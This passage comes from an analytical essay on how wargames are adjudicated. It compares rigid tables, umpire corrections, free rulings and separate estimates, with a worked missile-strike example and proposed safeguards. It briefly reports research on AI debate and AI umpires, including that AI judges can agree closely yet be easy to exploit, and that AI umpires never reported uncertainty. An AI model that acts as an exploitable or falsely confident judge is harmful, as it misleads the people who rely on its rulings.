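The gains in accuracy were on questions that had a correct answer, which one of the two debaters was usually defending. In a wargame, both plans may be bad, and perhaps nobody in the room knows, for example, whether a neutral government would open its port. Elasky and colleagues say their experiments do not show whether debate works on less clear-cut tasks. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones when there is no objective answer.

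Most of these experiments also asked judges to pick an answer, whereas the assessors in a matrix game have to set odds. Someone can correctly prefer plan A to plan B and still give it a 90 per cent chance of success when the true chance is 60. Rahman and colleagues provide some evidence on this, because their judges also stated how confident they were. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. Judges' confidence was more realistic after a debate, when they scored 0.231, than after talking to a single adviser, when they scored 0.335. However, a person who gave the same answers but always claimed 70 per cent confidence would have done slightly better than the debate judges, scoring about 0.21.

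The experiments are most relevant to claims in a wargame argument that someone can check, such as whether a harbour is deep enough for loaded tankers, rather than whether the whole landing would succeed. Assessors are more likely to judge the depth correctly if an opponent gains by exposing a mistake, both sides can produce the harbour chart, and the assessors read it for themselves. Once they agree on the depth, they still have to decide how much it changes the landing's odds of success, which none of these experiments tested.

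## Mixed methods and the choice between them

Evidence can settle only some of the questions that many wargame moves raise. For example, a chart shows whether loaded tankers can enter a harbour, but not whether the government that owns it will let them in. Organisers therefore often combine methods in the same game. Some let an umpire correct a table's results, and others use different methods for different questions.

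### Tables that both sides can read

Umpires at Halsey Alfa, a research programme at the Naval War College, work from tables but can depart from them. Small groups of student officers play out a war with China, and neither team has to follow official doctrine. *Building Warfighting Competence* draws on LaVopa's nearly two years in the programme. Halsey Alfa and its sister programme on Iran have completed more than 100 games since 2003. The games look only two years ahead, so the players fight with forces that already exist.

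Koerner told the 2022 forum that the umpires assess every shot, some singly and others in groups. According to Burns and colleagues' summary of his talk, the umpires follow each attack through six steps: finding the target, fixing its position, tracking it, choosing a weapon, firing, and checking the damage. A very accurate missile can still fail if Red's satellites lose the carrier before launch. The umpires' tables draw on weapons tests, exercises, studies of real operations and intelligence. Most are spreadsheets that every team can open, so a player who loses a ship can check the odds.

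LaVopa values this openness. He warns against a "black box mentality", in which people with access to secret programmes vouch for a weapon and the players cannot examine the claim. However, open tables may be less accurate, because the programme plays at the Secret level and more highly classified sources may describe the enemy better.

The tables also draw on a book of combat assessments from earlier student games. If one of those games overstated the effectiveness of missile defences, the inflated figure could enter the book and affect later games. The later results would then match the earlier ones but would not be independent evidence for them.

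Repeated play can make an error in an adjudication table more harmful. *Planning for the Kamikazes* (Hanley, 2017) describes Halsey games in which one team learned the other's overall plan and revised its own, and then the teams swapped places. They continued until neither team could do better by changing its plan, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. This is a good way to find strong plans, but if the table overstates a weapon's effect, it will also lead both teams to rely on that weapon. An umpire who can overrule the table can prevent this, but only if they notice the error. Neither the summary of Koerner's talk nor LaVopa's article gives the share of results that umpires change, so outsiders cannot tell how much the outcomes depend on umpires' judgment.

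### Dividing the work

Turnitsa argues that organisers often choose a method out of necessity. Computer games tend to be rigid because the software needs data prepared in advance, while tabletop games tend to be looser and less detailed. Each kind lacks the other's advantages. In 2016 he described a tabletop game on a large touch screen, then in early development at the Georgia Tech Research Institute. The computer could calculate a range of likely results for a battle, and one would be chosen at random or by the referees. Referees might also be free to change the result or ignore it.

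If referees always chose the most plausible result, rare disasters would disappear from the game, as they can under free adjudication. Referees could instead use the dice result and overrule it only when they can name a factor missing from the model.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Influence Wargaming Handbook* (2023) covers games about changing what people think and do. It recommends a form of semi-rigid adjudication in which players discuss the result the rules give before the outcome is final. In a game for the UK's Strategic Command, the rules were a diagram that linked actions such as patrols and lobbying to effects such as poverty and crime. The game controller could accept, adjust or overrule the outcome the group proposed.

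The ministry reports that the players debated little because they trusted the diagram. That trust may have been justified, but people may also hesitate to argue with a printed answer, in which case the discussion adds little to the rules.

Other games use a different method for each kind of question. At McGill University in Montreal, more than 100 people typically spent a week each year playing out a civil war in the invented country of Brynania. A die and a combat table settled the fighting, a spreadsheet tracked humanitarian aid, and the course instructor alone judged the politics. Sharing that job proved difficult because one statement could affect many groups, and a single run could produce 16,000 emails.

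Australian defence researchers had more trouble with iWarrior, a game about cyber operations, electronic warfare and influence. They used fixed rules where they could and judgment elsewhere, but each kind of player had a separate model of the world. The organisers found it very difficult to keep track of information across the models.

Epstein proposes a similar division for grading the work of AI systems. Fixed rules would settle anything a computer can check, such as whether a system kept its commitments, and a judge would decide the rest. The evaluators would publish the judge's share of the score. If the judge controls 15 per cent of a score, replacing the judge can change it by at most 15 per cent. Epstein has not tested this design. The limit also applies only when the score is the sum of separate parts, and in a wargame one ruling can change everything that follows.

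### One move under two methods

Suppose Red has a missile battery on the shore of a strait. Blue orders aircraft based in an allied country to fire two missiles at it, and hopes the ally will keep the base open afterwards. The umpire judges the strike and the ally's reaction separately.

A table based on weapons trials gives each missile a 60 per cent chance of destroying the battery. Both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent of the time, so the strike has an 84 per cent chance of success. But the trials used stationary targets, and Red has ordered the battery to move this turn. The umpire therefore lowers each missile's chance to 40 per cent and writes down the reason. The strike now has a 64 per cent chance of success. Blue rolls 70 on percentage dice, which is above 64, so both missiles miss the battery, and one hits a fishing village.

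Nobody is playing the ally, so five people now separately estimate the chance that its government keeps the base open. They wait until after the strike because the government would be reacting to the result. Their cards show 20, 30, 40, 50 and 70 per cent. The umpire takes the median, 40, and Blue rolls 55.

| Question | How the umpire set the odds | Chance | Roll | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
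| Does the strike destroy the battery? | Table gave 84%; umpire lowered it because the battery was moving | 64% | 70 | No |
| Does the ally keep the base open? | Median of five separate estimates | 40% | 55 | No |

This record shows that the umpire's correction decided the strike, because a roll of 70 would have succeeded at the table's odds. The correction may also have lost Blue the base. If the missiles had destroyed the battery and hurt nobody, the median might have been 70 per cent, and the roll of 55 would have kept the base open. Reporting only that the umpire changed one number would therefore mislead readers about how much the correction affected the outcome.

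### Where persuasion can still enter

Argument can still affect the strike even when a table is used. Red's player may have pointed out that the battery was moving, which is a sound reason to lower the odds. A confident player might also win a correction for a poor reason, such as the courage of the battery's crew. The correction in the example lowered the strike's chance of success by 20 percentage points, more than a single one-point reason can lower it under the two-dice rule.

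Players also have a motive to appeal selectively. Blue will challenge the table when it rates Blue's strikes as difficult, and Red when it rates them as easy. The team that argues better will tend to win more corrections. An organiser could limit this advantage by capping the size of each correction. If the umpire could take no more than 10 percentage points off each missile's chance, the strike would have had a 75 per cent chance and Blue's roll of 70 would have succeeded. But in this case the cap would have blocked part of a justified correction.

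Argument can sway the estimates about the ally even more, since no table limits them. Organisers could at least measure this effect with a procedure the US Marine Corps uses. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the corps trains information specialists with a matrix game whose adjudication RAND developed. Judges give each action draft scores for difficulty and planning before the teams debate it. One team then gives three reasons why the action will work, the other gives three why it won't, and the first team replies. The judges add a score for the debate, revise their draft scores if necessary, and roll dice against the total. If the organisers keep the draft scores, they can calculate how much each debate changed the odds, but not whether the change was right.

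### Matching the method to the question

In *Dice, Risk & Adjudication*, Mouat divides engagements into four kinds and separately lists places where a designer can find the odds. He does not pair the kinds with methods, but the available evidence suggests the pairings in the last column.

| Engagement | What matters most | Possible evidence | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fights | Individual skill and experience | Personal records, such as a marksman's hit rate | Dice with modifiers |
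| Fires, such as missile strikes | Weapon performance | Weapons trials and past combat | Rigid table, with recorded corrections |
| Battles | Relative strength, training and posture | Historical analysis and ratings of each force's experience | Combat table that an umpire may adjust |
| "Unmeasurable", such as politics, morale, influence and cyber | Human nature, or a lack of data | Personal judgment | Separate estimates, an expert umpire, or a player in the role |

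Mouat illustrates the simplest of these methods with a marksman who hits 80 per cent of the time, which means a roll of 8 or less on a ten-sided die. Tiredness and a moving target each lower that number by one, so a tired marksman firing at a moving target hits 60 per cent of the time.

Designers can write precise rules even for things nobody has measured. In iWarrior, a successful meeting with a local leader changed an audience's sentiment score by 20 per cent. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that such numbers usually make results more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. It advises against using them without validated formulas for combining them. The opposite mistake is to let players debate a missile's reliability when trial data exist.

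Every choice has a cost.

| Method | Speed | Consistency | New ideas | Ease of challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | Slow to prepare, usually quick to play | The same odds every time | Count only if the rules include them | Critics can dispute a printed number, but not a secret or very complex model |
| Semi-rigid | Needs a table and time for discussion | Depends on how freely umpires change results | The umpire can allow for them | Good if umpires record every change |
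| Free | Little to prepare, but each ruling takes thought | Varies with the umpire | Count if the umpire understands them | Poor unless umpires give reasons |
| Argument with separate estimates | Slow when there are many moves | Varies with the group | Any player can raise them | Players can object before the ruling, but the final number is hard to check |

The ministry calls free adjudication relatively rapid, whereas Turnitsa says it takes a lot of time. Both can be right, because a free umpire doesn't have to build a table before the game but may need to discuss hundreds of orders during it. A sponsor who wants to compare two missile defences should usually accept slow preparation in return for consistent odds, while one who wants to discover unfamiliar threats has more reason to accept inconsistent rulings.

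### Safeguards and the evidence for them

The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that nobody has definitively proved any approach to influence wargaming, but it recommends several safeguards for rulings, most of which would suit other wargames. None of its seven case studies compares games with and without a safeguard, so evidence of the safeguards' effects has to come from elsewhere.

Umpires should state how confident they are in a ruling, so that a sponsor doesn't treat a guess about an ally's government like a result from missile trials. Epstein's test is discouraging, because his panel of AI umpires never reported being unsure. Human umpires may be better at recognising doubt, but his test cannot show whether they are.

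The ministry also wants umpires to record their reasons, which guards against unsupported rulings and helps analysts trace a result to an assumption. Recording reasons does not guarantee consistency. Epstein's AI umpires gave reasons, but their rulings were still inconsistent, especially under free adjudication. He did not test whether the rulings would have been less consistent without reasons.

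The ministry recommends a separate team of critics to catch assumptions that umpires overlook. It calls them a red team, but they are not the players on the Red side. They question the method during development and the rulings during play. Epstein predicted that rulings would survive a player's rebuttal but could not test this because the players were scripted. In the AI debate experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a critic helped most clearly when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. This suggests choosing critics who know the subject, but the experiments did not test critics in wargames.

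Rotating umpires between games keeps one person's habits from affecting a whole series. LaVopa warns that a single biased viewpoint can influence the conduct and outcome of a game. But the moves also change from game to game, so a different result may have nothing to do with the new umpire. Asking a second umpire to rule on recorded moves would show the umpire's effect more clearly. When Epstein did this with AI umpires, a different umpire changed only slightly more outcomes than a second run of the same one. Rotation would also be difficult in a game like Brynania, where the instructor needed to know everything that had happened.

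Downes-Martin and colleagues list dependence on a single technique among the barriers to a valid wargame, and comparing several techniques reduces that dependence. The ministry cites iWarrior as an example, but that game mainly used different techniques for different actions, so it could not show whether they would agree on the same action. Epstein's experiment, which did compare methods on the same moves, shows that a comparison can reveal which rulings depend on the method, but not which method is right.

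Using every safeguard on every move would take too long. The ministry suggests identifying important outcomes and giving them extra attention. In the missile battery example, the strike deserves a second opinion because both the battery and the base depend on it.

### When the methods agree

The ministry advises organisers to look for results that several techniques produce, because such agreement helps build confidence. Agreement should build much less confidence when the techniques rely on the same assumption.

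Suppose a table, a free umpire and a group with estimate cards each have a 30 per cent chance of approving a bad convoy plan. If their mistakes are independent, all three approve it only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7 per cent of the time. But if their mistakes come only from relying on the same deep-water exercise, they will all be right or all be wrong, so all three approve it 30 per cent of the time. Adding a fourth method that relies on the same exercise would not help.

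AI umpires can share assumptions too. Epstein gave all four members of his panel identical instructions, so a misleading instruction could have affected every ruling. He cites Roy and colleagues, who found that AI judges can agree closely and still be easy to exploit.

Agreement among people has the same weakness. LaVopa reports that officers in more than 25 briefings could not find fault with Halsey Alfa's analyses. This is some evidence that the analyses are sound, because the officers know ships and weapons. But they belong to the same navy as most of the people whose tests and exercises supplied the tables, and may share those people's assumptions about how the navy's weapons would perform in a war.

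Downes-Martin and colleagues recommend using outside reviewers and testing questionable assumptions. In the convoy example, the organisers could change the assumed water depth and ask for all three rulings again. They could also consult someone whose knowledge comes from working in shallow water. If that person rejects the plan, the organisers would have a specific reason to check the exercise data before trusting the three rulings.
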